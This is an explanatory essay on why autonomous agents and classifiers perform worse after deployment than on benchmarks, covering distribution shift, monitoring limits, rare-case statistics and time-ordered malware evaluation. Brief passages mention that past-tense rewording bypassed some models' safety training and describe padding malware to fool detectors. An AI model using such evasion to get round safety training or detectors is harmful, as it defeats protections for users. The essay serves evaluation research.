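# Open-world evaluation of autonomous agents: why performance declines after deployment and how to test for it

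## What open-world evaluation is and why performance declines

Open-world evaluation tests an autonomous agent under conditions that the tester has not fully specified in advance. An agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over several steps with little human direction. It observes its surroundings, acts, and uses the result to choose its next action. Most agents today consist of a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text) and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. Driverless cars are also agents, though they have different parts.

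Developers mostly measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, run in a controlled environment. A coding benchmark, for instance, might give an agent several hundred known bugs in real programs and count the fixes that pass an automatic check. Once the agent is deployed to real users, requests come from people who have never seen the benchmark, websites and databases change without notice, and a few people stand to gain if the agent makes a mistake.

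The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that performance on tests before deployment does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which draws on research published before December 2025. The statement is therefore a judgement based on a body of research, without a single estimate of the gap's size.

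Bengio and colleagues trace the gap partly to weak construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. On a multiple-choice test, a model can reach the right option by a shortcut that doesn't work elsewhere, so even a decent score may be a poor guide to its behaviour. In one study they cite, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. The experiment shows that a benchmark can miss a large difference in behaviour, but not how often this happens after deployment. Testers also can't list every way a model might fail in advance. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get around some models' safety training. Even something as ordinary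 as a pop-up advertisement on a website can derail an agent's whole task.

### The closed-world assumption

The problem is older than language models. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why machine learning had made so little headway in network intrusion detection, which involves monitoring network traffic for signs of attack. Researchers often had software learn a profile of normal activity from harmless traffic and raise an alarm at anything that deviated from it. They had published a great deal on this approach, but the people who ran real networks rarely used it. Sommer and Paxson argued that finding attacks is a fundamentally different task from those machine learning does well. A program that recommends films looks for more of what it has already seen, while an intrusion detector has to notice things it has no examples of.

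The closed world of their title is the data set, in which every kind of case that matters is already present. Applied to agents, the closed-world assumption is that deployment will contain only the kinds of case that the test contained. People make this assumption without noticing when they take 90% on a benchmark to mean 90% at work, though few would defend it if asked.

Changing the detection technique does not remove the closed-world assumption. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Botacin et al., 2024) compares two ways of building an attack detector. One learns from labelled examples of both attacks and harmless activity. It does well on known attacks and their close variants but rarely catches new ones. The other learns only what is normal, so it has a better chance of catching new attacks, but its alarms are hard to explain. The first still depends on future attacks resembling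 past ones, and the second depends on future harmless activity resembling the harmless activity it learned from.

In security, that kind of resemblance does not last long. Ceschin and colleagues cite figures that 68% of phishing emails blocked by Gmail differ from one day to the next, and that 30% of Windows malware (harmful software) released each day may belong to unknown families. Most work companies give agents surely changes more slowly, so the security figures are more useful as a warning about the mechanism than as a forecast of its speed.

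### Two meanings of "open-world"

The phrase "open-world evaluation" also has a second, narrower meaning. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) uses it for studies that give an agent one or a few long, messy, real-world tasks and judge the result mainly by a close reading of the agent's logs. The paper's rationale is that benchmarks can overstate or understate what an agent can do. "Open-world case study" is a clearer name for these studies, and it leaves the broad term for any test whose conditions the tester has not fully specified.

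Kapoor and colleagues classify a study along five dimensions:

- whether it takes place among live users, services or platforms;
- whether the task would take a person days or weeks, over many dependent steps;
- whether there are few enough tasks to inspect each one closely;
- whether people may step in when the agent hits an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability under test;
- whether the verdict rests on reading logs rather than on one aggregate score.

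No single dimension decides whether a study qualifies as open-world in the narrow sense, so a study can qualify even when its surroundings are largely closed. They count an experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions), although it ran inside a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the outside world. A trial that has an agent serve 10,000 real customers and reports only the share who were satisfied is plainly open-world in the broad sense, but it fails most of the tests on the list.

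The two kinds of study also measure different things. A case study with human help available tests the most an agent can do under favourable conditions. Someone about to deploy an agent usually wants to know how reliable it is, meaning how consistently, robustly and predictably it behaves. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a single success may be weak evidence of how a typical attempt will go.

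### Five causes, and one invented airline

A useful explanation of why an agent does worse in use than in the laboratory has to be more specific than "the real world is messy." Ceschin and colleagues give a more specific one for security software. They follow the construction of a detector stage by stage and treat data collection, labelling, delayed labels, drift and adversaries as separate problems with separate remedies. For agents in general, five causes explain most of these declines: incorrect assumptions, data-quality failures, distribution shift, edge cases and evasion.

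An example helps to tell them apart. The airline and all figures about it, here and below, are invented. The airline uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the booking, checks the fare rules, and then pays, refuses or passes the case to a member of staff. Before launch, the developer tests the agent on 200 laboratory tasks, and it passes 180 (90%). Six months later, the airline finds that the agent handles about 75% of requests correctly.

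*Incorrect assumptions* are false beliefs about users, tools or surroundings that the developer built into the agent or the test. The developer's staff wrote the 200 test messages, so each contains a booking number and one clear request. Real customers write that the flight was a disgrace, that they want their money back, and that their wife's ticket is on the other email. Nothing changed after launch; the test misrepresented customers from the start. Ceschin and colleagues report a real example from malware detection, with two models, each trained on malware from a different region. Each model missed a much higher share of malware from the other region than from its own. The incorrect assumption was that malware from one region is representative of malware from another.

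*Data-quality failures* are errors that come from wrong labels, faulty scoring, leaked answers, or missing or malformed inputs. Suppose that the airline's answer key is wrong on 10 of the 200 tasks because its author misread the fare rules, and that the agent misreads them in the same way. The agent is then credited with 180 passes when it should have 170, or 85%. A faulty key can also mark correct answers wrong, which lowers the score. In security research, the labels are often guesses. Ceschin and colleagues note that some researchers label every program from an official app store as harmless, although earlier work had found malware in programs from trusted sources. A model trained on such labels learns to classify some malicious behaviour as harmless.

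*Distribution shift* is any difference between the cases an agent was built or tested on and those it encounters in use. Its two main forms call for different responses.

With *input shift*, the mix of cases changes while the right response to each case stays the same. The airline's 90%, taken at face value, is an average over two kinds of task. The agent got 95% of the 160 plain cancellations right and 70% of the 40 altered itineraries, which is 152 + 28 = 180 of the 200 tasks. If winter storms then raise altered itineraries to half of all requests, the overall success rate falls to 82.5%, halfway between 95% and 70%, even though the agent handles each kind of request as well as before.

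With *concept drift*, the correct response to the same input changes over time. In March, the airline replaces cash refunds on cheap tickets with vouchers. A message that warranted a refund in February now warrants a voucher, and an agent that still follows the old rules gets it wrong even if it understands the message. An agent that looks up the current rules each time may avoid the error, provided someone updates the page. Re-running the old benchmark would not reveal the problem because its answer key is also out of date.

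Ceschin and colleagues list four patterns of concept drift, and all four could turn up at a refund desk:

- *Sudden drift* replaces the old concept at a stroke, as the voucher rule does.
- *Gradual drift* mixes old and new until the new one has taken over; staff might grant an exception now and then, later usually, and in the end always.
- *Incremental drift* moves in steps too small to notice singly, such as a cancellation fee that rises by a few cents a week.
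- *Recurring concepts* go away and come back, like a waiver that applies every December.

An *edge case* is a rare situation that the design or the test did not cover. For example, a customer holds one ticket for flights on three airlines, has flown the first leg, and has lost the second because a partner airline cancelled it. Suppose one request in 5,000 involves such a ticket. Even if the developer had drawn the 200 tasks at random from real requests, there would have been about a 96% chance that none of them included one. At 10,000 requests a month, the deployed agent would receive about two such requests a month. Mistakes on them can also be expensive, since a ticket like this may be worth more than 50 ordinary ones.

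*Evasion* means deliberately shaping inputs to make the agent err. A fraudster sends the refund agent 30 different stories, finds that it pays for a bereavement with a scanned letter, and sends that story again under 100 names. Even if the agent mishandles only one kind of story in 30, its average error rate is misleading because the fraudster decides how often that kind arrives. Malware authors do something similar when they append pieces of harmless programs to a malicious file. The file works as before, but much of what a detector reads in the raw bytes is now harmless. Ceschin and colleagues describe a malicious file that detectors rated as malware with 91.69% average confidence. When the file was disguised with such padding and a harmless-looking outer program, the detectors rated it as harmless with 93.28% average confidence.

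The five causes overlap. Taken literally, the definition of distribution shift also covers customers who write unclearly. Evasion leads to concept drift, because once the airline learns of the bereavement fraud it will demand more proof, which changes the right response to honest bereaved customers too. It is still useful to separate the causes because they need different remedies. Reading 100 real emails before launch would have exposed the assumption that customers write clearly, but reading old emails would not have revealed the voucher rule.

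### Decline, or a score that was too high from the start

"Performance declines after deployment" can describe two different situations. Suppose a refund agent scored 90% on a benchmark before deployment and handles 75% of requests correctly in June. It may have handled 90% correctly in its first week and become less accurate since, or it may have handled only 75% correctly from the start. A customer in June cannot tell which happened, and neither can a manager who compares the June figure with the benchmark score.

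A real decline in performance requires monitoring and updates to the agent, its rules and its test. If the starting score was inflated instead, the test needs to be improved, and monthly retraining would waste money because performance never declined.

Malware research shows how large the inflation can be. In one case that Ceschin and colleagues describe, a detector that turned Windows programs into greyscale images reached almost 90% accuracy after the researchers filtered the data down to fewer malware families. On unfiltered data, which is closer to what a real detector faces, accuracy was about 35%. The gap came from the choice of data, not from changes in malware over time. Less obviously, shuffling old and new samples together before splitting them into training and test sets also inflates the score, because the model learns from programs that appeared after some of those in its test.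 A deployed detector cannot do this. Language model scores can be inflated by contamination, in which benchmark questions end up in the training data. According to Bengio and colleagues, most developers do not track or disclose it.

False assumptions and faulty answer keys cause problems from the first day, while concept drift and evasion usually take time to develop. Edge cases are harder to classify because the weakness exists at launch but only shows as requests accumulate, so the growing number of strange failures can look much like decay. Input shift can be present at launch or develop later, depending on whether the test used the wrong mix of inputs or the mix changed afterwards.

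Both histories can contribute to the gap. To separate them, the airline needs a third number, the agent's true success rate in its first week. Staff would draw a random sample of that week's requests, work out the right answers under the rules then in force, and compare them with what the agent did. If the result is 82%, then 8 of the 15 missing points were already missing in the first week, and the other 7 are real decline. The samples have to be fairly large. With 200 requests from the first week and 200 from June, the margin of error is about 8 points, so a 7-point difference could be due to chance. With 1,000 from each, the samples would be large enough to distinguish that difference from chance.

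Even a careful airline will learn late whether its agent acted correctly, because customers appeal and banks reverse payments weeks afterward. Ceschin and colleagues report the same delay in security, where antivirus programs' labels for a new threat may not stabilize until 20 or 30 days after its release. During those weeks, a detector can fail against the new threat while its measured accuracy still looks fine.

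## What theory says about performance under changed conditions

Until the appeals and reversed payments come in, the airline has only the requests as evidence. Statistical theory describes fairly precisely how much the airline can infer from them.

Let x be a case as the agent receives it (the customer's message, the booking and the fare), and let y be the correct response. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of case and correct response. It splits into two factors:

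P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) is how often each case x occurs. P(y | x) is the probability that y is the correct response to x, so it reflects the rules of the job and any uncertainty that remains given x. The joint distribution P(x, y) differs between a benchmark and deployment.

### Input shift, concept drift and label shift

In input shift, which statisticians usually call covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. The airline's winter storms were an example. A developer who knows that only P(x) has changed can estimate the new overall success rate without new labels, by reweighting the old success rates by the new mix of cases, as in the storm calculation. This fails for kinds of case missing from the old test, because they have no old success rate.

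With concept drift, P(y | x) changes. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives an example from chest X-rays. Doctors might have labelled certain hazy patches as bacterial pneumonia before 2020, but might label the same patches as COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

Label shift is a change in P(y), the share of cases that call for each response, while P(x | y) stays the same. If fraudulent claims to an airline double but look the same as before, the airline has label shift. Label shift also changes P(y | x) wherever x leaves doubt about y. For instance, the same cough is more likely to mean infection during a pandemic.

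The names for types of shift vary widely between fields. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) lists eight names for label shift alone, including "prior probability shift", "target shift" and "global drift".

### One detector at three base rates

Label shift can ruin a detector's usefulness even if the detector works exactly as before. Suppose that a detector flags 95% of malicious cases (its true-positive rate) and 1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). Under label shift both rates stay put, because each type of case looks the same as before. Precision, the share of flagged cases that really are malicious, does not. If π is the share of all cases that are malicious, then

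precision = 0.95π / (0.95π + 0.01(1 − π))

For 10,000 cases, this gives:

| Share malicious | Malicious cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Precision | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,750 | 50 | 99% | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 950 | 90 | 91% | 98.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% | 99% |

From the top of the table to the bottom, overall accuracy rises while precision falls sharply. In the last row, a program that never flagged anything would also be 99% accurate. If the refund agent used this detector to accuse customers of fraud, about half the people it accused would be honest.

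Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, discuss this mistake, the base-rate fallacy, in malware research, where tests need realistic ratios of malicious to benign software. They collect estimates of the share of Android apps that are malicious, which range from about 6% to 16.3%. Over that range, the precision of the detector in the table would rise from 86% to 95%.

### What can change around an agent

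A detector makes one decision per case, whereas an agent makes many and changes its surroundings as it goes. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TIMEWARP*, a benchmark for agents that use websites, describe each site as a partially observable Markov decision process. This is a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts on a system it can only partly see. The agent sees a web page, for example, but not the database behind it. The model has separate parts for the starting situations, for what the agent observes in each situation, for what each action does, and for the reward. Each part can change on its own:

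- *The task mix.* Storms bring more altered itineraries.
- *The observations.* The booking system moves the fare class to a second tab. The booking is the same, but the agent sees a different page.
- *The effects of actions.* The "cancel" button starts to cancel the return flight as well.
- *The scoring rule.* Under the voucher rule, a cash refund that used to count as a success is now a mistake.

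A test can hold some conditions fixed. Ishmam and Marino built six versions of each of three websites, in styles from different eras of web design, and kept the tasks and data the same. Any difference in success between versions therefore comes from the site. But the versions differ in both appearance and workflow, so a drop in success doesn't by itself show which caused it.

An agent's actions also affect its later inputs. What it sees at step 10 depends on what it did at steps 1 to 9, so a new model can encounter different pages even if the customers and the website stay the same. A mistake can take the agent to a page that no successful laboratory run reached. The theorems below are about classifiers, which make single decisions on inputs they do not influence. These theorems apply most directly to one decision within a task, such as whether to pay, and only by analogy to a whole task.

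### A limit on error after deployment

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a classifier's error under changed conditions. They call the original setting the source and the new one the target; here these are the laboratory and deployment. For a classifier that chooses between two answers, and leaving out a term for sampling error that shrinks as the samples grow, the limit is:

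target error ≤ source error + ½ · d + λ

*Source error* is the share of laboratory cases that the classifier gets wrong. The developer has labels for these cases and can simply count.

The divergence, *d*, measures how much laboratory and deployment inputs differ, based on how often classifiers of the type in use disagree on them. Each pair of such classifiers has one disagreement rate on laboratory inputs and another on deployment inputs, and *d* is twice the largest gap between those two rates for any pair. Disagreement matters because an error is a disagreement between the classifier and the correct answer. If one classifier of the same type gave the correct answers in both settings, the error rate of the classifier in use could differ between the settings by at most half of *d*.

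Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate d, because checking whether two classifiers disagree does not require labels. In practice, Ben-David and colleagues trained another classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it does little better than chance, the two sets look alike. But this estimate can be too low, so a limit calculated from it is not guaranteed.

The joint error, λ*, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier of this type can achieve. It is small when one such classifier works well on both the source and the target.

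The voucher rule shows why λ matters. Suppose 30% of requests come from holders of cheap tickets who were owed cash in February and are owed vouchers from March. The mix of requests does not change, so d is zero. Any fixed rule about when to pay cash gets each of those requests wrong for either February or March, so λ is at least 0.30. If λ is exactly 0.30 and the agent's error in February was 10%, its error in March can be at most 40%. An agent that keeps following the February rules can reach 40% if all its February mistakes were on other requests.

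Estimating λ requires the best joint classifier's target error, which can't be measured without correct answers from deployment. Inputs alone are not enough because, in general, the correct answers in one setting need not be related to those in the other. Ben-David and colleagues add that a developer with enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a classifier from the source.

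In their own experiment, they trained classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of one kind of product and tested them on reviews of clothing. They judged λ negligible because words of praise are much the same for a book and a shirt, so they left it out. Target error was higher when the source reviews were more distant from clothing reviews, as the theory predicts. For books and DVDs, however, the estimated distance alone was well above ½, so the limit on error was higher than the error rate expected from guessing. The formula works better for ranking changes by risk than for predicting an error rate.

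Later work has not removed the problem. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that the limits it reviews depend on the same factors, and notes that zero divergence between inputs may not be enough to keep error low. These limits also concern average error, so they offer little assurance against an attacker who can repeatedly send the worst input.

### What monitoring without labels can detect

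Most companies have plenty of unlabelled data from deployment but few labels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, a classifier's accuracy in deployment cannot be determined from unlabelled data, even if the laboratory distribution and the distribution of deployment inputs are both fully known. Determining it also requires an assumption about the shift that is strong enough to fix P(y | x), the probability of each label given an input, in deployment.

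A small calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose that the airline's agent flags every request with a scanned letter as fraud and pays all the others. In the laboratory, 200 of 1,000 requests had a letter. In June, 400 of 1,000 do. Both of the June columns below fit that observation:

| Requests per 1,000 | Laboratory | June, if input shift | June, if label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, fraudulent | 80 | 160 | 320 |
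| Letter, honest | 120 | 240 | 80 |
| No letter, fraudulent | 20 | 15 | 80 |
| No letter, honest | 780 | 585 | 520 |
| Agent's error rate | 14% | 25.5% | 16% |

Under input shift, the share of letters that are fraudulent stays at 40%, and the agent wrongly accuses many more honest customers. Under label shift, 80% of fraudsters still send a letter, but there are four times as many fraudsters. The airline can't tell which shift has occurred by counting letters. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) shows more generally that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of shift.

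Collecting more unlabelled requests would not help either. According to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), additional unlabelled inputs make the estimate of P(x) more precise but cannot determine which of the compatible labelling processes produced the data. The paper limits this claim to shifts of unrestricted form. If the airline has good independent reasons to believe that only the mix of requests has changed, it can calculate the new error rate.

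Experiments support this. González and colleagues tested six methods for estimating the share of each class, such as fraud, in unlabelled data. Many methods that had been robust to label shift in earlier tests were not necessarily robust to other shifts, and none coped with every kind of shift they simulated.

Some methods are still useful in practice. Garg and colleagues proposed one that relies on the model's confidence in each answer. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of laboratory cases. The developer finds the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed, then measures the share of deployment cases that exceed it. If only 78% do, the estimated accuracy is 78%. On a range of image and text datasets, this method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues accept that it must fail for some shifts, and the voucher rule would be one.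 The agent would remain just as confident about paying cash, so the estimate would stay at 90% throughout March.

Monitoring without labels can therefore detect that requests have become longer, that a new kind of document has appeared, or that the agent refuses more often. It can't establish whether any of this has made the agent less accurate, and it misses a rule change that doesn't change the requests. An alarm is a good reason to have staff label a sample of recent cases, but the airline also needs to label some random cases every month because accuracy can fall without an alarm.

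### Small errors in long tasks

A small decline in per-step success can cause a large decline in task success. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any failure ruins the task, then the task succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete 82% of 20-step tasks. If a change of website lowered its per-step success rate to 97%, it would complete only 54% of them. To complete 90%, it would need to get about 99.5% of steps right.

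The steps in a real task are rarely independent. An agent that misreads the fare rules at step 3 is likely to go wrong at steps 7 and 12 for the same reason. This concentrates errors in fewer tasks, so more tasks succeed than the formula predicts. If an agent gets 60 steps wrong across 100 tasks of 20 steps each, 97% of its steps are right. About 54 tasks succeed if those errors are scattered at random, but 97 succeed if all the errors fall in three tasks.

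An agent can also recover from errors. If it notices and repairs half of them, its success rate per step rises from 97% to 98.5%, and it completes 74% of its tasks. But later steps can be harder than early ones because the agent has more earlier pages and messages to keep track of. In that case, a per-step success rate measured on short tasks overestimates performance on long ones. The exact calculation multiplies together each step's chance of success, given that every earlier step succeeded. This doesn't assume that steps are independent, but it does require data from complete tasks of the relevant length.

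### Rare cases and clean test runs

The three-airline ticket was an extreme edge case, but a 200-task test usually misses more common ones too. If a situation arises once in 1,000 tasks, the chance that 200 randomly drawn tasks don't include it is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%.

An agent that never fails in testing can still fail a fair number of times later. If it fails each run independently with probability p, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 200 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 150 failures a month at 10,000 requests a month. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failure-free runs.

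The runs have to be independent and drawn from the mix of cases the agent will meet. Running 20 tasks ten times each also produces 200 runs, but they are mostly evidence about those 20 tasks.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the exact form of this rule to driverless cars. In the United States, human drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

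That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. A fleet would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles, enough to observe 96 deaths, to estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%. It would need about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same 100 cars, to show that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. By comparison, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by the end of 2015.

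More common failures are easier to test for. A fleet needs only 3.9 million failure-free miles to show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million for reported crashes. A larger fleet would finish sooner but would still need to drive the same number of miles. The calculation also assumes that the car doesn't change during testing. If a developer replaces the driving software halfway through, it is unclear how many of the old miles still count. A company that changes its agent's model every few months has the same problem with old test runs. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot establish safety by test-driving alone, and recommend adding simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies. They also warn that some uncertainty will remain even with these methods.

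The rule of three counts failures without distinguishing between kinds. The Good-Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the approximate probability that the next case will be of a kind nobody has seen yet. It is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once, divided by the number of cases. If staff sort 1,000 randomly chosen requests by kind and 30 kinds appear only once, the chance that the next request is of a new kind is about 30/1,000, or 3%.

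If we set aside each of the 1,000 requests in turn, 30 of them are of a kind that does not appear among the other 999. Each unseen kind may be extremely rare, perhaps one request in 5,000, but there can be enough of them to make up 3% of the work.

The figure depends on how finely staff divide requests into kinds. It does not indicate how well the agent will handle new kinds. It also requires a random sample of real requests, so the airline could not calculate it from 200 test messages that its developer's staff wrote. Finally, it assumes that future requests will come from the same mix as past ones.

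### When deployment itself changes the data

The agent itself can make that last assumption fail. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. D(θ) is the distribution of cases that arises once a model with parameters θ is in use. Each model therefore produces its own target distribution, whereas ordinary theory has a single one.

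Perdomo and colleagues use credit as an example. A bank charges more interest to borrowers its model rates as likely to default, and the higher payments make default more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the actual default rate is 6% plus 0.4 times the predicted rate. A model that predicts 5% leads to a default rate of 8%. The bank takes this for drift and retrains. The new model predicts 8%, and 9.2% of borrowers default. With further retraining, the predicted and actual rates both settle at 10%.

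Perdomo and colleagues call such a point stable, meaning that the model is optimal for the distribution it produces. Retraining does not always reach a stable point. If the factor in the example were above 1 instead of 0.4, each round would push the default rate higher. A stable point is also not necessarily a good one. At 10% the bank's predictions are correct, but fewer people would have defaulted if interest rates had been lower.

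Deploying a model can change either the distribution of its inputs or the relation between inputs and outcomes. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes how a model that predicts less risk could lead to cheaper loans, which some borrowers who had looked risky before could then repay. That would appear in the data as concept drift, a new relation between a borrower's features and repayment. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that customers may also alter their financial details to get a better rating, which changes the inputs.

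The refund agent could have both effects. It replies within a minute at any hour, so people who would never have waited on the phone now send in weak claims. The airline can't detect this by testing the agent on archived requests, however many it uses, because customers wrote them to human staff. A live trial with 5% of customers would show part of the effect, but not what happens once people on travel forums work out which wording gets a refund.

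## Re-testing on data in time order

If archived requests are dated, researchers can use them to measure how quickly an agent's performance declines as its customers change. They train a system on cases up to some date, freeze it, and test it on each later month in turn. They then compare the results with those of the usual laboratory test, which shuffles the whole archive and splits it at random, so that both the training and test sets contain old and new cases. Researchers can't use archived requests to measure how an agent changes its own customers.

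Most of the evidence comes from malware detection, where researchers have large archives of dated programs with antivirus verdicts. The detectors in these studies are classifiers, not agents, and Kan and colleagues describe concept drift as a bigger problem in Android malware than in image and text classification. The rate of decline therefore does not carry over to agents, but the test design does, as do the mistakes that make results look better in testing than they will in deployment.

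### Why a random split inflates the score

The standard procedure in malware research is ten-fold cross-validation. Researchers shuffle the archive, split it into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. This method is sound for data that don't change. But malware comes in families of closely related programs, and after a shuffle the training set probably contains at least one member of every family in the test set. A deployed detector must also recognize families that didn't exist when it was trained.

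The fault, called temporal leakage, occurs when information from after the moment of prediction gets into the training data. The airline would cause it by tuning its refund agent on a random half of the year's requests and testing it on the other half. When tested on requests from early March, that agent would already have seen vouchers, which the agent in use on 1 March had not.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp et al., 2022) surveys 30 security papers and lists ten pitfalls, several of them related to this mistake. Kan and colleagues link data snooping (training on information that would not be available in use) and spurious correlations to the mishandling of time, and they link sampling bias and the base-rate fallacy to an unrealistic mix of cases.

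### TESSERACT's three constraints

TESSERACT is both a set of rules for a fair test and a program that enforces them. There are three rules:

- *Training precedes testing.* Every training sample must be older than every test sample.
- *All samples in a test share a time window.* The malicious and the harmless apps in a monthly test must both come from that month.
- *The share of malware is realistic.* For Android, Kan and colleagues settled on about 10%.

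Earlier researchers had already proposed that training data should predate test data. The rule that harmless apps and malware must come from the same time window prevents a less obvious problem. If the harmless apps come from a 2016 archive and the malware from a 2013 one, a detector can do well by learning to tell the age of apps from the version of Android's functions they use.

The 2019 version of *TESSERACT*, which Kan and colleagues later extended, measured how breaking these rules changes detectors' scores. It re-ran two well-known detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. Drebin uses features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid uses the pattern of calls between an app's functions. The scores below are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of malware that the detector flags. In the time-ordered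 tests, the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016.

| Detector | Malware in training and test | Random split | Time order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 10% | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 10% | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Drebin | 90% | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| MaMaDroid | 90% | 0.97 | 0.96 |

When malware makes up a realistic 10% of the data, testing in time order lowers Drebin's score by 33 points and MaMaDroid's by 51. The claim that performance can fall by "up to 50%" is best read as 50 points, since MaMaDroid lost 61% of its original score.

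When 90% of the test apps are malware, the decline almost vanishes, even though the test is in time order. This is because F1 depends on the share of malware in the test. A program that flags every app would have a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 0.95, so Drebin's 0.94 is no better. With 10% malware, the same program would score 0.18. A researcher can therefore put the data in the correct order and still miss the decline by using the wrong proportion of malware.

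Rankings change too. MaMaDroid's developers had reported an F1 of up to 0.99, on data with 86% malware, which was the best reported result of the three detectors in the study, but it performed worst under the constraints. Such disagreements are common in security research. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, compares three careful studies of network intrusion detectors that each ranked a different kind of algorithm first. One gave random forests (collections of decision trees) 99.9% accuracy against 98% for two kinds of neural network. Le argues that the studies' designs explain the contradiction better than the algorithms do, since the studies differ in every respect known to change scores by more than the gaps between the algorithms.

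### Area Under Time

A test on 48 successive months produces 48 scores. To compare detectors by a single number, Kan and colleagues defined Area Under Time (AUT), the area under the curve of monthly scores, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If s₁ to s_N are the scores for N months, then

AUT = 1/(N − 1) · [ (s₁ + s₂)/2 + (s₂ + s₃)/2 + … + (s_{N−1} + s_N)/2 ]

For monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.8, 0.65 and 0.55. AUT is the mean of these three averages, 0.667. An ordinary average of the four scores would be 0.675. AUT is slightly lower because it gives the first and last months half the weight of the others.

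AUT measures average performance over a period, but it is easy to misread as a measure of decline. A detector that scores 0.667 every month has the same AUT as the one above, and so does one that climbs from 0.5 to 0.9. AUT also depends on how long the period is. Anyone who wants to know whether performance fell needs the monthly scores as well.

### Four years without an update

The 2024 version extended the archive to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. It compared Drebin with DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. On a random split, Drebin scored 0.85 and DeepDrebin 0.84. When they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on the next four years without retraining, their AUTs were 0.50 and 0.49.

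Drebin's AUT was 0.72, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39 in successive years. It was already down to 0.75 in the first three months, so about 10 points of the drop came before the detector had aged noticeably, and most of the rest came in the following two years. Near the end of the fourth year, Drebin recovered to 0.55 for three months, then fell to 0.14 for the last three. A test on a single late quarter could have produced either figure, which is a good reason to test on every period in between.

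The overall score also doesn't show which kind of error increased. For the first two years, precision held steady while recall fell. The apps that the detectors flagged were still mostly malicious, but the detectors caught a shrinking share of all malicious apps. A company that checked only the flagged apps would have found little wrong. Similarly, staff who review only the requests that the refund agent refused will never see the fraudulent ones it paid.

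In 2019, the neural network looked more durable than Drebin, with an AUT of 0.64 against 0.58 over two years of data. The difference disappeared over the four years of the longer archive, and Kan and colleagues now say that their earlier claim does not hold consistently.

### Weaker drift in Windows and PDF files

Kan and colleagues repeated the exercise on two other archives and found much less drift. One holds about 404,000 Windows programs from 2017 and 2018. A detector trained on its first three months had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months. Its F1 dropped after January 2018 and then settled at a lower level. Some of that drop occurred because the archive's creators had deliberately put malware that was harder to detect into the 2018 part.

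The other archive holds PDF files from 14 weeks of 2012. The detector, trained on the first four weeks, had an AUT of 0.97 over the remaining ten, with only brief dips in performance. Ten weeks may be too short for much drift to appear.

Windows changes more slowly than Android, and the PDF format hardly changes at all, so we would expect weaker drift in both than in Android. But the three archives also define malware differently. An Android app counted as malware if at least 4 antivirus programs flagged it, a PDF file if at least 5 did, and a Windows program only if at least 40 did. Malware that 40 programs flag is probably easier to catch. The comparison therefore suggests that drift varies a lot between domains, but it doesn't measure how much.

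### Late labels and missing hard cases

Any archive needs correct answers, and in security these can take much longer to settle than the 20 or 30 days that Ceschin and colleagues reported. Kan and colleagues cite work that found antivirus verdicts became stable only after about a year, and they chose an archive old enough for its verdicts to be stable.

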